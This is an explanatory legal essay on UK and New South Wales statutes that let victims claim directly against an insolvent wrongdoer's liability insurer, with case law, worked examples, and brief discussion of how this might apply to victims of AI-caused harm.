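# Direct claims by victims against an insolvent wrongdoer's insurer, and whether victims of an AI catastrophe should have them

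## Why insurance money may not reach the victims of an insolvent firm

Liability insurance covers what a person or firm must pay for harming others. If an insured haulage company's lorry injures a pedestrian and a court awards damages, the insurer pays them up to the policy's limit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to victims of torts, the civil wrongs (such as negligence) for which courts award damages.

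The arrangement works as long as the firm is there to claim on its policy and hand the money over. If the firm is bankrupt, dissolved or missing, the victim may have a good claim against it but be unable to collect, and have no claim against its insurer. A direct action lets an injured person claim in their own name against the wrongdoer's liability insurer, or against another body that has guaranteed payment. Some legislatures have created direct actions for nearly every liability policy, others only for particular dangers such as road traffic, oil spills or nuclear power. Whether victims of an AI catastrophe should have one is still an open question, and these older laws are the best guide to what it would involve.

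### The insurer's promise

Under a liability policy, a firm, which lawyers call the insured, pays a premium, and the insurer promises to indemnify it, which means to cover whatever it loses by being liable to someone else. Under English law, the insured suffers this loss only once a judgment, an arbitration award or an agreement has established that it is liable, not when the accident happens. *Third Parties (Rights Against Insurers) Act 1930*, a 1998 consultation paper by Britain's two law-reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, sets out this rule.

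The victim is not a party to the insurance contract, so under the doctrine of privity they cannot enforce it, however much they stand to gain from it. This hardly matters while the firm is solvent, because the firm claims on the policy and pays the victim, or asks the insurer to pay the victim on its behalf. An English statute of 1999 relaxed privity by letting outsiders enforce a contract written for their benefit, but it has done little for accident victims. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wrote in their 2001 report, *Third Parties*, that they saw no obvious reason for an insurer to write a liability policy that way and knew of no insurer that had.

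### The 1928 cases and the Act of 1930

Two motor accident cases in the law reports for 1928 showed how privity worked when the insured was insolvent. In the first, a car belonging to the Harrington Motor Company knocked down a pedestrian named Chaplin. According to the headnote of *Chaplin v. Harrington Motor Company, Ltd. (In Liquidation)* (1927) in Lloyd's Law Reports, the company's insurers ran its defence and lost. The court delayed enforcement of the judgment so that the company could appeal, and in the meantime the company went into liquidation. The insurers then paid the damages, about £500, to the liquidator, who gathers in a failed company's assets and shares them among its creditors. *Re Harrington Motor Co Ltd, Ex parte Chaplin* records that he treated Chaplin like any other unsecured creditor, with no special interest in the insurance money. The Court of Appeal reluctantly agreed.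 Lord Hanworth, who presided, regretted that he could not set the sum aside for Chaplin, whose misfortune had produced it.

In the second case the driver, Hood, went bankrupt before his victim had obtained judgment. According to the headnote to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Hood's Trustees v. Southern Union General Insurance Co. of Australasia, Ltd* (1928), his right to an indemnity passed to his trustee in bankruptcy, who does for an individual what a liquidator does for a company. Hood nevertheless purported to release the insurer from the policy for far less than the claim was worth. The victim could claim only in Hood's bankruptcy, and any insurance money went to the general body of creditors, according to the summary of *Hood’s Trustees v Southern Union General Insurance Company of Australasia Ltd*.

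The Attorney-General, Sir William Jowitt, described the Harrington case to the House of Commons in October 1929 and called the £500 a "fortunate windfall" for the company's other creditors (Hansard 1929). He said one of the judges had remarked that the best thing a man of doubtful solvency could do for his creditors was to run into the most expensive thing he could see. Jowitt also said that victims who won judgment after the bankruptcy were even worse off, because they could not claim even a creditor's share.

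Parliament responded with the *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 1930* (UK Parliament, 1930). Its sponsor in the Lords, Earl Russell, said the aim was to "earmark" the money for the injured person (Hansard, 1930). Under section 1, when an insured person becomes bankrupt, or an insured company goes into winding-up or receivership, the insured's rights against the insurer in respect of the liability pass to the victim. The insurer then owes the victim what it would have owed the insured, and the victim can still claim any shortfall in the insolvency. A clause that cancels the policy or changes the parties' rights on insolvency has no effect. The drafters borrowed this transfer of rights from the Workmen's Compensation Acts, which already gave injured employees a claim on a bankrupt employer's insurer.

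Some members of the Commons wanted the 1930 Act to go further. Mr Atkinson, the member for Altrincham, had earlier introduced a Bill under which the insurer would have held the money on trust for the injured person. It would also have covered solvent motorists who collected from their insurers and spent the money on themselves, which Atkinson thought at least as unjust as the insolvency cases. The government limited the Act to insolvency. An Act of 2010, in force since August 2016, has replaced the 1930 Act, and Reed Smith's *The Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010*, a law firm's note on recent cases, calls it the principal route to recovery when a policyholder fails.

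### Victim against creditors

In a simple example, a firm has assets of £10m and owes £90m to lenders, suppliers and others. It also owes £20m to a person it negligently injured, and it has liability insurance with a £20m limit. The table leaves out secured debts and the costs of the insolvency.

| Situation | What the creditors share | Victim receives | Other creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
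| No accident | £10m among £90m of debts | nothing due | £10m (11p in the pound) |
| Accident, no policy | £10m among £110m | £1.8m | £8.2m (9p) |
| Accident and policy, no direct claim | £30m among £110m | £5.5m | £24.5m (27p) |
| Accident and policy, direct claim | £10m among £90m | £20m, from the insurer | £10m (11p) |

The insurer pays £20m in both of the last two rows, so the choice between them only affects how the money is divided between the victim and the other creditors. Without a direct claim, the other creditors gain £14.5m from the accident, which is the outcome the judge joked about, whereas a direct claim leaves them exactly as well off as if it had never happened.

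The main reason to prefer the victim over other creditors is that the insurance money exists only because of the injury. A pedestrian also has no way to guard against the firm's insolvency as a bank can, by investigating the borrower, charging for the risk or taking security. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted in 2001 that the people who relied on the 1930 Act were often vulnerable, such as injured former employees of defunct companies.

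The other creditors can reply that the firm paid its premiums out of funds that would otherwise have gone towards their debts. On this view the policy is an asset like any other, and insolvency law shares assets equally among unsecured creditors. The victim did not bargain for the policy and probably did not know of it. Mr Justice Toulson gave weight to this argument in the England and Wales High Court's *Tarbuck v Avon Insurance* (2000), where a solicitor wanted his fees out of a bankrupt client's legal expenses policy. Toulson imagined a hospital that treats a patient without asking about insurance, and a patient who then goes bankrupt. He found it hard to see on what principle the hospital could claim money from a medical policy it had never relied on. He therefore read the 1930 Act as covering only liabilities that the law imposes, and not ordinary contract debts. The Court of Appeal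 overruled that reading in 2004.

The other creditors benefit from the premium even when the victim has a direct claim, because the policy removes a £20m claim on the firm's assets and raises their payout from 9p to 11p in the pound. This weakens the argument from premiums. The objection is stronger where one creditor fares better than another with the same sort of claim. Someone the firm injured in a way the policy did not cover will collect a few pence in the pound, while the insured victim is paid in full. A commercial customer with an insured claim for financial loss also goes ahead of an unpaid supplier, though both chose to deal with the firm. In 1998 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered confining the Act to compulsory insurance, or to claims for death and injury, but provisionally favoured keeping it for all liability policies.

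### Kinds of claim, kinds of defence

The 1930 Act gives the victim a transferred right, which means the victim takes over the insured's own claim under the policy, including any weaknesses. An independent right comes from a statute or treaty and does not depend wholly on what the insured could have claimed. Louisiana had the purest version of an independent right. According to the Commissions in 1998, liability policies there were for the benefit of injured persons, who could sue the insurer whether or not the insured was solvent.

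The difference between a transferred right and an independent right matters when the insurer refuses to pay. The insurer may raise a liability defence, arguing that the firm owes less or nothing, for example because the driver was careful or the victim stepped into the road without looking. Or it may raise a policy defence, arguing that the insurance contract excuses it from paying even if the firm is liable. Atkinson gave the Commons an example of a policy defence. A motorist had answered "No" when his insurer's application form asked about defective eyesight. He was short-sighted, though he saw perfectly well with his glasses on. Some years later he drove into the back of another car, killing one man and badly injuring another. The insurer repudiated the policy because of that answer, and the victims' side got nothing. A victim with a transferred right faces both kinds of defence, whereas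 an independent right normally removes some or all of the policy defences but not the liability defences.

In some dangerous industries, a firm must show a regulator in advance that it can pay for any harm it may cause. A guarantor is an insurer or other body that certifies to the regulator that it will cover the firm's liabilities up to a set sum.

Insurers buy reinsurance to cover part of what they must pay out, which leaves the victim two contracts away from the reinsurer's money. The UK Parliament expressly excluded reinsurance from the 1930 Act. Some reinsurance contracts contain a cut-through clause, which lets someone other than the insurer claim directly from the reinsurer. In 1998 the Commissions recorded doubts about whether such clauses were valid in English law because of privity, the rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it. By 2001 they thought a 1999 statute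 might have made the clauses enforceable. In the largest disasters, a backstop (a public or industry-wide fund, indemnity or reinsurance scheme) may pay for losses above what private insurance covers. If the backstop takes the form of reinsurance, it owes payment to insurers rather than to victims.

### The judgment-proof problem

All of this assumes that the firm bought a policy, and it may not have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a party has less reason to buy insurance if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. An injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, since that is all it can lose.

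In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss from an accident. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)L*. Under strict liability, where an injurer must pay for every accident it causes, a risk-neutral injurer with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p(x)y* instead, so it takes too little care. Suppose a $5,000 precaution would cut the chance of the accident in Shavell's example by ten percentage points. The precaution is worth buying because it reduces expected harm by $10,000, but it saves the injurer only $3,000, so the injurer won't buy it. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability.

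The same reasoning discourages injurers from buying insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of its premium pays for losses that it would never have borne. In the model, a risk-neutral injurer whose assets fall short of the harm buys no liability insurance, and a risk-averse one buys none below a certain level of wealth. The usual remedy is to make insurance compulsory. Shavell finds that compulsory cover leads a firm to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe its care and price accordingly, but that if they cannot, full cover removes what incentive it had to be careful. His example is an electric utility worth $200m that must carry a $1bn policy for a nuclear plant and then economises on training its operators. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, added that such requirements may wrongly shut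 out some firms with few assets.

Trout reports that studies of environmental liability find a strong judgment-proof effect, and that one study of oil and gas drilling found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The extent of the problem in AI depends on the company. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds it acute among firms that sell AI legal help, which are often young and thinly funded. For developers of the most advanced models, Trout took $20bn as roughly the most cover one company could buy. He thought a liability of that size was very unlikely to ruin Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon but could easily ruin several of the start-ups. He used accounts from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. He concluded that competitive pressure and overconfidence probably discourage care more than limited assets do.

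Direct action does little about any of this. It creates no cover if the firm bought no insurance, and it puts no more of the firm's own assets at risk. In the £20m example, the insurer pays the same sum with or without the statute, so it has no reason to change the premium, and the firm has no new reason to be careful. Incentives change only where the insurer would otherwise have paid less, either because nobody was left to claim on the policy or because the insurer had a policy defence that the statute removes. In those cases, the insurer has more reason to raise the premium and watch the firm's conduct.

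Members of the Commons made a simpler version of this complaint in 1929. The Bill did nothing for someone seriously injured by a driver who had neither money nor insurance, and one member said Parliament should settle the question of compulsory insurance before passing it. Shortly afterwards, the Road Traffic Act 1930 required motorists to insure against liability for killing or injuring other people.

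## The UK Act of 2010: how a claim passes to the victim

The 1930 Act gave the victim an insolvent firm's rights against its insurer but left open when the victim could enforce them. In *Post Office v Norwich Union* (1967), Lord Denning held that a victim had to establish that the firm was liable, and for how much, before suing the insurer. He reasoned that the firm could not have claimed on the policy any earlier, and that the victim took over the firm's rights subject to the same limit. This rule, which the House of Lords confirmed in *Bradley v Eagle Star* (1989), made the victim's rights slow and expensive to enforce.

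### What went wrong under the 1930 Act

Mrs Bradley could not establish her former employer's liability because the company no longer existed, and she was too late to ask a court to restore it to the register of companies. She therefore lost her claim against the insurer as well. Parliament then relaxed the time limit for restoring companies, but only for claims over injury or death. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission used her case in their 2001 report to show how requiring victims to establish the wrongdoer's liability first could defeat a claim altogether.

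Dissolved companies caused a second difficulty. Most companies end without any insolvency procedure, because the registrar strikes them off once they have stopped trading. Of the 116,600 companies that left the register in 1998–99, only 17,400 (15 per cent) had been through a formal winding-up. Striking off did not trigger the 1930 Act, so a victim had to get the company restored, put it into an insolvency procedure, in some cases obtain permission to sue it, win a judgment for a definite sum, and then start a second action against the insurer. The Commissions looked at 1,299 applications to restore companies and found that the courts had granted every one, so the step added cost without filtering out bad claims. The action against the company was often artificial, because the insurer usually ran the defence in the company's name.

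Victims also had to do much of this without knowing whether there was a policy worth claiming on. The 1930 Act gave them a right to information about the insurance, but the courts held that this right, too, arose only after the victim had established liability. A paraplegic man named Burns had won a negligence judgment against his insolvent former employer, but the damages had not yet been assessed and the insurer claimed to have repudiated the policy. The Court of Appeal refused to order early disclosure of the insurance details, although it recognised that assessing the damages would be expensive. Members of Parliament had expected otherwise in 1930. One of them, R. A. Taylor, said that injured people should have the relevant facts before they resorted to the "expensive and uncertain processes of the law". The Court of Appeal eased the problem in 2004 by allowing requests before liability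 was established, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010).

The Commissions doubted that Parliament had intended the rule in *Post Office*. The workmen's compensation law behind the 1930 Act had expressly allowed the injured worker and the insurer to argue between themselves about the employer's liability.

### Fifteen years from report to commencement

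The Commissions proposed to keep the transfer of rights and remove the obstacles to it. One respondent to their consultation wanted to replace the transfer with a new right for the victim. The Commissions rejected this because they aimed to help the victim only where the insured was liable and the insurer had already agreed to cover that liability, and a transferred right fits those two conditions exactly. They also rejected an Australian approach, under which the liquidator claims on the policy and the victim has a secured right to the proceeds. A liquidator with other concerns might drop a claim that could be won, and all the creditors would bear the cost of a failed claim.

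The government accepted the report in 2002, and the new Act received Royal Assent in March 2010. Officials then found that it was in some respects narrower than the Act it was to replace, so bringing it into force would have taken protection away from some victims. It left out some kinds of dissolution and all the special insolvency regimes for particular industries, as the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Regulations 2016* (2016) explains. Parliament filled some of the gaps in 2015 and gave ministers a power, described in the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), to add or remove qualifying events by regulation. Ministers used that power to fill the rest. A Commons committee heard in April 2016 that the Act could now start without harming anyone the old law protected, according to Hansard's *Delegated Legislation Committee*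 (2016). The Act came into force on 1 August 2016.

The Ministry of Justice expected a small net benefit to business, with total effects well under £1m a year. The figure is small for a reform that took fifteen years because the Act creates no new insurance money. It mostly saves the cost of unnecessary litigation.

The 1930 Act still governs cases where the firm both became insolvent and incurred its liability to the victim before 1 August 2016. *Third Parties (Rights Against Insurers) Act 2010*, guidance for official receivers (the public officials who handle bankruptcies and compulsory liquidations), cites the 2017 case *Redman v Zurich* on this point. According to the guidance, a victim under the old rules must still restore a dissolved company before pursuing its insurer. This matters most for diseases that take decades to appear, such as the asbestos cancer mesothelioma, which a Treasury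 minister singled out when she argued for the 2015 changes.

### When the rights pass

Suppose racking in a company's warehouse collapses in March 2024 and injures an employee's spine. The company stops trading, and in January 2025 the registrar strikes it off the register. The employee has a good claim in negligence. The company held employers' liability insurance, which a 1969 statute makes compulsory.

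She can claim directly against the insurer under the UK Parliament's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010* (2010) only if the company is a "relevant person", the Act's term for an insured whose rights can pass to its victims. Sections 4 to 7 list the qualifying events, and the table gives the main ones.

| Insured | Main events that make it a relevant person |
|---|---|
| Individual (section 4) | Bankruptcy, a voluntary arrangement with creditors, a debt relief order |
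| Individual who has died (section 5) | Formal administration of the estate as insolvent |
| Company or other body (section 6) | Winding-up, administration, receivership, provisional liquidation, a voluntary arrangement, a court-approved compromise with creditors, or a special regime for firms such as banks, railways and water companies |
| Dissolved company or other body (section 6A) | Dissolution under UK law, unless the dissolution has since been reversed |
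| Scottish trust (section 7) | Sequestration (the Scottish form of bankruptcy) or a protected trust deed |

Some of these events can happen to a solvent company, which may wind itself up and pay everyone in full. All of them involve a loss of control. Lord Justice Bingham explained the 1930 Act as applying "upon an insured losing the effective power to enforce its own rights", and the Commissions took this as their test for new events. Section 6A leaves out ordinary partnerships because they technically dissolve whenever a partner leaves.

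Under section 1, the insured's rights against its insurer pass to the victim once the insured has incurred a liability that its policy covers and has become a relevant person, in either order. In the example, the company incurred the liability in March 2024 and became a relevant person when it was struck off in January 2025, so its rights passed to the employee that day. The transfer needs no court order or notice, and she may not have known that the company had been struck off.

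The date of the transfer matters because the insured can no longer release the claim after it, so a settlement like the one the bankrupt Hood attempted in the 1920s cannot affect the victim. Before the transfer, the insured and the insurer may settle on whatever terms they like. In *Normid Housing Association v Ralphs* (1989), the victim had a claim of about £5.7m, and the insurer and the insured wanted to settle the policy for £250,000, its disputed limit. The Court of Appeal refused to stop them, because the victim did not yet have any rights under the 1930 Act.

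Several consultees wanted the new Act to apply to settlements that a policyholder makes with its insurer when close to insolvency. The Commissions declined because insurers and policyholders would then be unsure whether any settlement was final. They noted that a court could probably freeze a settlement that was part of a plan to cheat the victim, and that insolvency law might allow challenges to settlements at an undervalue. Both remedies depend on the victim finding out about the settlement, and a victim has no right to information about the policy before the transfer. A firm that is short of cash can therefore still settle with its insurer for too little, even when its victims will soon need the cover.

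Section 8 limits the transfer to the amount of the insured's liability. If a policy covers £100,000 of damages and £15,000 that the firm has already spent on its defence, the victim takes over the right to the £100,000, while the right to the £15,000 stays with the firm or its liquidator.

### The first letter

The employee must first find out who the insurer was. Under Schedule 1, a victim can send the insured a written notice asking about the policy, but her employer no longer exists. She can instead send a notice to anyone she reasonably believes can answer, such as an insurance broker, a former director or a suspected insurer. She must also reasonably believe that the company was liable to her, that it was insured and that its rights have passed to her, and the notice must set out the facts she relies on. Compulsory insurance gives her grounds for believing that there was a policy.

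She writes to the company's broker. Within 28 days the broker must give her whatever she has asked for from a fixed list:

- whether there is a policy that covers her claim, or might reasonably be thought to, and if so its terms and the insurer's name;
- whether the insurer has told the company that it denies liability;
- details of any proceedings between the insurer and the company about the claim;
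- how much of any limit on the policy has already gone to other claimants;
- whether a lender has a fixed charge over the insurance money.

A broker that cannot answer must explain why. If someone else now has the relevant document, the broker must give whatever details it can about who that is. If the broker ignores the letter, the victim can ask a court to order a reply. Legally privileged material is exempt, and a policy term that forbids disclosure has no effect.

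The insurer need not give its reasons for denying cover. The Commissions first proposed requiring them, but insurers often change their grounds once proceedings begin, so an early list could mislead the victim. The insurer will have to give its reasons in its formal defence anyway.

A small minority of those the Commissions consulted opposed any such right to information. They argued that insurance was a private matter and that disclosure would encourage speculative claims against whoever had money. They could also point out that the victim of a solvent firm has no right to see its policy, even after winning judgment. The Commissions replied that after a transfer the victim already owns rights under the policy, and should not have to litigate to discover whether those rights are worth anything. The requirement of reasonable belief also gives some protection against speculative requests for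 information.

The right does not help someone who cannot find a person with the information. In November 1999, insurers adopted a tracing code for employers' policies, under which they recorded policies and gave details on request. Other kinds of insurance had no equivalent in 2001.

### Suing the insurer

Once the broker has answered, the employee can start proceedings against the insurer alone, without restoring the company to the register or asking for the court's permission. This is the main change from the 1930 Act. Under section 1 she may bring proceedings before establishing the company's liability, but she cannot enforce the policy until she has established it.

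Section 2 lets her do both in one action by asking for two declarations (formal rulings on the parties' legal position), one that the company is liable to her and one that the insurer must cover that liability. An English court can normally choose whether to grant a declaration, but here it must grant them if she proves her case. It can then order the insurer to pay. Scottish courts follow almost the same procedure under section 3. If the policy requires disputes to go to arbitration, she can ask the arbitrators for both rulings.

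The insurer can contest the declaration on the company's liability with any defence the company would have had, including that the victim sued too late. It can also contest the declaration on its own liability by raising defences under the policy, most of which survive the transfer. A victim may ask for only one of the declarations. For example, a victim who is close to winning against the company itself might just want to know whether the insurer will have to pay.

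Once the action has begun, she can require the company's former officers and employees to disclose relevant documents, such as inspection reports on the racking. Under the old law, some victims would have had to restore the company just to get such documents.

Suppose the insurer argues at trial that the racking was sound, that the employee had ignored a warning sign, and that the policy did not cover that warehouse. The judge finds that the company was negligent and that the policy covered the warehouse, values the employee's injuries at £180,000, and takes off a quarter for her own carelessness. The court makes both declarations and gives judgment against the insurer for £135,000. The insurer will probably have to pay her legal costs as well. When insurers fought such cases in the insolvent firm's name, they could sometimes avoid paying a successful claimant's costs, for instance if the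 policy turned out not to cover the claim.

Some consultees had objected to deciding liability and cover in the same proceedings. If the victim fails to prove negligence, any money spent arguing about the policy is wasted. The insurer might also want to deny that the insured was careless while alleging, as a reason not to pay, that the insured had acted fraudulently. The Commissions accepted that costs would rise in a few cases, but noted that most claims involve no complicated dispute about cover and that many never reach court. A judge can also order a split trial. An insurer sued in its own name can plead the two conflicting defences as alternatives. The insured can stay out of the case, and the declarations bind it only if it is a defendant.

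The new procedure caused a problem for insurers that the reformers had not dealt with. An insurer that pays a victim may want a contribution from others who share the blame, such as other firms that exposed a worker to asbestos. To claim it, the insurer may need the dissolved company restored to the register. Victims no longer had any reason to apply for restoration, and insurers were often out of time to apply themselves. Regulations in force since November 2018 allow insurers to apply at any time in personal injury cases, according to the law firm DWF's note *Changes to third parties rights against insurers* (2018).

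### What the victim can still claim from the firm

Under section 14, a victim who has taken over the firm's insurance rights can claim from the firm only the amount of its liability that exceeds what she can recover from the insurer. If the employee's claim had been worth £300,000 and the policy had only £200,000 left, she could still have claimed £100,000 from her employer. She would get none of that from a dissolved company with no assets. If the company were in a voluntary arrangement that paid its creditors 10p in the pound, she would get £10,000 on top of the £200,000.

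In that situation, the arrangement reduces only the uninsured £100,000. Under the 1930 Act, a voluntary arrangement could also reduce the victim's claim against the insurer, and the victim might have to make expensive court applications to prevent this. The Ministry of Justice notes that section 14 also covers the insurer's own insolvency. The victim can then claim from the firm what the insurer cannot pay, but a victim eligible for the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which compensates customers of failed financial firms, must apply to it first.

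### Firms that do not answer

If the warehouse company had stayed solvent and ignored the employee's letters, she would have had no claim under the Act. The Commissions had asked whether rights should also pass when the insured had "disappeared" or was in "financial difficulties". Consultees strongly opposed both ideas, because the terms were hard to define and might cover people who were able and willing to pay their debts. The Commissions agreed and kept to a precise list of circumstances.

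The employee would then have to sue the company itself. If it did not pay the judgment, she could petition to have it wound up. A winding-up order would make the company a relevant person, and its insurance rights would pass to her, along with the right to ask about the policy. This can take a long time, and until the order is made she may not know whether there is any insurance. A company that has vanished will often become a relevant person without a winding-up order, because the registrar can strike off a company that is no longer carrying on business. The registrar cannot strike off a missing individual, so a victim must first get a bankruptcy order or wait for another listed event.

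The precise list gives insurers certainty about whom they owe, which has some value. But when a firm stays silent, the loss falls on the injured person, who is usually less able to bear it than the insurer.

### Foreign insolvencies

Filing for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a business under court protection, does not make a US company a relevant person, because sections 4 to 7 list only procedures under UK law. Section 6A does not apply either, since "dissolved" there means dissolved under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland. The Act makes no general provision for equivalent events abroad. A victim of such a company therefore has no transferred right under the Act, even if a London insurer wrote the policy.

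The restriction was deliberate. The Commissions asked what link with Britain a case should need to fall under the new law. The most popular answer was that the insured should be bankrupt or wound up in Britain, because the law existed to protect victims from domestic insolvency rules. The Commissions added that recognition of a foreign insolvency under the European rules of the time would not transfer any rights. The same should hold if a British court recognises a Chapter 11 case today, since recognition is not a listed event.

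If the insured enters a listed procedure, the Act applies under section 18 regardless of any other foreign element, such as where the accident happened, where the victim lives or which country's law governs the policy. Someone injured in Texas by a British company in administration can rely on the Act, but they still need a court with jurisdiction over the insurer.

Victims of a foreign company may be able to use the Act if an English court winds the company up, because the order would make it a relevant person. The court can do this if the company has assets in England, and the Commissions noted that these may include a possible claim under the Act itself. Even without assets, the court may act if the company has a sufficient connection with England. However, the victim must first persuade a judge to open a second insolvency alongside the American one, and the Commissions wrote that Scottish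 courts had no power to wind up foreign insureds.

The Commissions also foresaw the opposite problem, that recognising a foreign insolvency might block a claim the Act would otherwise allow. The United Nations model law on cross-border insolvency suspends lawsuits about the debtor's liabilities once a court recognises the main foreign proceeding. The Commissions recommended that Britain exempt claims against insurers from this suspension when it adopted the model law.

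### New South Wales: no insolvency, but permission to sue

The Australian state of New South Wales chose a different trigger when it reformed its law in 2017. A 1946 statute had given victims a charge (a form of security) over the money an insurer would have to pay. The charge caused so many problems of interpretation that the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Third party claims on insurance money* (2016) recommended replacing it with a direct claim against the insurer.

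Section 4 of the NSW Parliament's *Civil Liability (Third Party Claims Against Insurers) Act 2017 No 19* (2017) lets a claimant recover from the insurer whatever the policy would pay for the insured's liability. According to the NSW Parliament's *Civil Liability (Third Party Claims Against Insurers) Bill 2017* (2017), the NSW Law Reform Commission had proposed that the defendant must have failed to pay or be unable to, and the government told legislators that its bill implemented all of the Commission's recommendations. Section 4 nevertheless omits that condition and does not mention insolvency. An employee whose solvent employer ignores her letters could therefore apply to sue its insurer in New South Wales, but not in Britain.

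Section 5 protects insurers by requiring anyone who wants to sue them to get the court's permission ("leave") first. The court must refuse leave if the insurer shows that it is entitled to disclaim liability, and otherwise has discretion. Under the 1946 statute, judges considered whether there was an arguable case and whether the defendant was unable to pay, so a firm's solvency may still matter when the court decides whether to grant leave.

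Two cases show how the requirement works. In *Rushleigh Services Pty Ltd v Forge Group Limited* (2018), shareholders had claims against a company in liquidation and its former directors. The Federal Court of Australia would not let them proceed against the company but did let them proceed against the insurers, according to the law firm Gilchrist Connell's *Limelight Issue No.86* (2018). In 2025 the state's Supreme Court refused leave to a building contractor's client. The contractor's professional indemnity policies required a written demand for compensation, and the client had only sent letters asserting a contractual right to pre-agreed damages. The client therefore had no arguable case that the policies would pay, according to the law firm Barry Nilsson's *Locked out by section 5* (2025).

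In Britain, a large majority of those the Commissions consulted opposed a leave requirement, and the 2010 Act does not have one. The practical difference from systems that require leave is reduced because an English insurer with a strong policy defence can ask the court to decide that point first. But the British claimant does not have to show an arguable case on the policy before suing, and has a statutory right to see its terms beforehand.

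New South Wales also gives the victim better protection against cheap settlements. Under section 10, a compromise between the insurer and the insured does not reduce what the insurer owes the victim, and a payment to the insured reduces it only if the money reaches the victim. The victim in *Normid* would have kept its claim under that rule. The right is otherwise no stronger than the British one, because section 7 lets the insurer use any defence it would have had against the insured and any the insured would have had against the victim.

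## When insurers can still refuse to pay under the UK Act

The 2010 Act gives the victim the insolvent firm's rights against its insurer, but generally no better rights than the firm had. If the firm misled the insurer when it bought the policy, or later broke one of the policy's terms, the insurer can usually use that as a defence against the victim too. In the *Post Office* case of 1967, Lord Justice Harman said that the victim cannot "pick out the plums and leave the duff behind". The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission quoted him in their 2001 report and kept the rule, with a few exceptions now in section 9 of the Act.

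### Defences that pass to the victim

When the Commissions wrote, an insurer could cancel a policy from the start if the firm had misstated or failed to disclose an important fact. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can now cancel a business policy on this ground only if the firm acted deliberately or recklessly, or if the insurer would have refused to write the policy had it known the truth. If the insurer would have charged more, it can reduce its payment in proportion. For example, if a firm paid £6,000 for a policy for which the insurer would have charged £10,000, the insurer need pay the victim only 60 per cent of an insured claim.

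The effect of breaking a policy term depends on the kind of term. If complying with a term is a "condition precedent" to payment, the insurer owes nothing unless the insured has complied, even if the breach did the insurer no harm. If the insured breaks a lesser term, the insurer can normally deduct only what the breach cost it, although a serious breach may allow it to refuse the whole claim.

The policy's exclusions and limit also bind the victim. But an insurer that defends a claim in its own name may have to pay its own legal costs, and arguably the victim's, on top of the limit, according to *Third Party (Rights Against Insurers) Act 2010*, a 2026 review by Weightmans, a law firm that acts for insurers.

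Section 10 lets the insurer deduct from the victim's payment any money that the firm owed it under the policy, such as unpaid premiums. The victim must also bear any excess, the first part of each loss that the policy leaves to the insured. Suppose a visitor injured in a warehouse wins £100,000, the policy has a £10,000 excess, and the insolvent operator still owes £4,000 in premiums. The insurer pays her £86,000, and she can claim the other £14,000 in the insolvency. In many cases, unpaid premiums give the insurer a complete defence.

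An injured employee is better protected, because 1998 regulations prohibit certain terms in compulsory employers' liability policies. The insurer cannot refuse to pay because the employer was careless about safety, or because of something the employer did or failed to do after the accident. It must also pay the employee without deducting an excess, though it may recover that sum from the employer.

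*Lonham v Scotbeef*, a 2025 Court of Appeal decision, shows how a victim can lose because the insured breached its policy. Scotbeef, a meat producer, used a cold store run by D&S Storage. In October 2019 six pallets of its meat came back mouldy, and it claimed £395,588, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. D&S said that its trade association's standard terms capped its liability, but a first trial found that those terms, and so the cap, did not apply. D&S then went into liquidation, and Scotbeef turned to D&S's insurer, Lonham. As the barristers Buckingham and Proctor explain, Lonham replied that D&S had promised to trade on those terms and that the trial had found it had not done so. The Court of Appeal held that D&S had breached warranties in the policy and that Lonham owed nothing, as Simmons & Simmons' *Representations and warranties under the Insurance Act 2015* (2025) reports.

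### Conditions that the victim can fulfil or ignore

Section 9 limits three kinds of policy condition. Under the first limit, anything the victim does towards fulfilling a condition counts as if the insured had done it. For example, if the policy requires notice of a claim, the victim can write to the insurer herself. Under the 1930 Act, a court might have held that only the insured could give that notice.

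The second exception concerns duties to give the insurer information or help. These no longer apply if they cannot be performed because the insured person has died or the insured company has been dissolved, even if someone later restores the company to the register. They still apply if the company is only in liquidation. The Commissions reasoned that a liquidator can usually answer the insurer's questions and has a motive to do so, because a victim whose insurance claim fails will want a share of the company's other assets. That reasoning is less convincing where the only person who knows what happened is a former director who won't cooperate.

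Section 9(4) expressly preserves the duty to notify the insurer of a claim, even after the insured is dissolved. The victim must therefore notify the insurer if the insured does not.

The third exception removes pay-first clauses, under which the insurer owes nothing until the insured has paid the victim. In marine insurance, the exception applies only to claims for death or personal injury.

### *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island*

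The rule on pay-first clauses reverses a 1990 House of Lords decision about two shipowners' insurers. Shipowners commonly insure their liabilities with protection and indemnity clubs, mutual associations whose members insure one another. The clubs' rules covered claims that a member "shall have become liable to pay and shall in fact have paid", according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Firma C-Trade S.A. v. Newcastle Protection & Indemnity Association (The Fanti)*. In *The Fanti*, owners of lost and damaged cargo had won a default judgment against a Ghanaian shipowner, which an English court then wound up, according to the article *Direct Recovery from P. & I. Associations*. The cargo owners claimed against the shipowner's club under the 1930 Act. The club answered that the insolvent shipowner had never paid them and never would.

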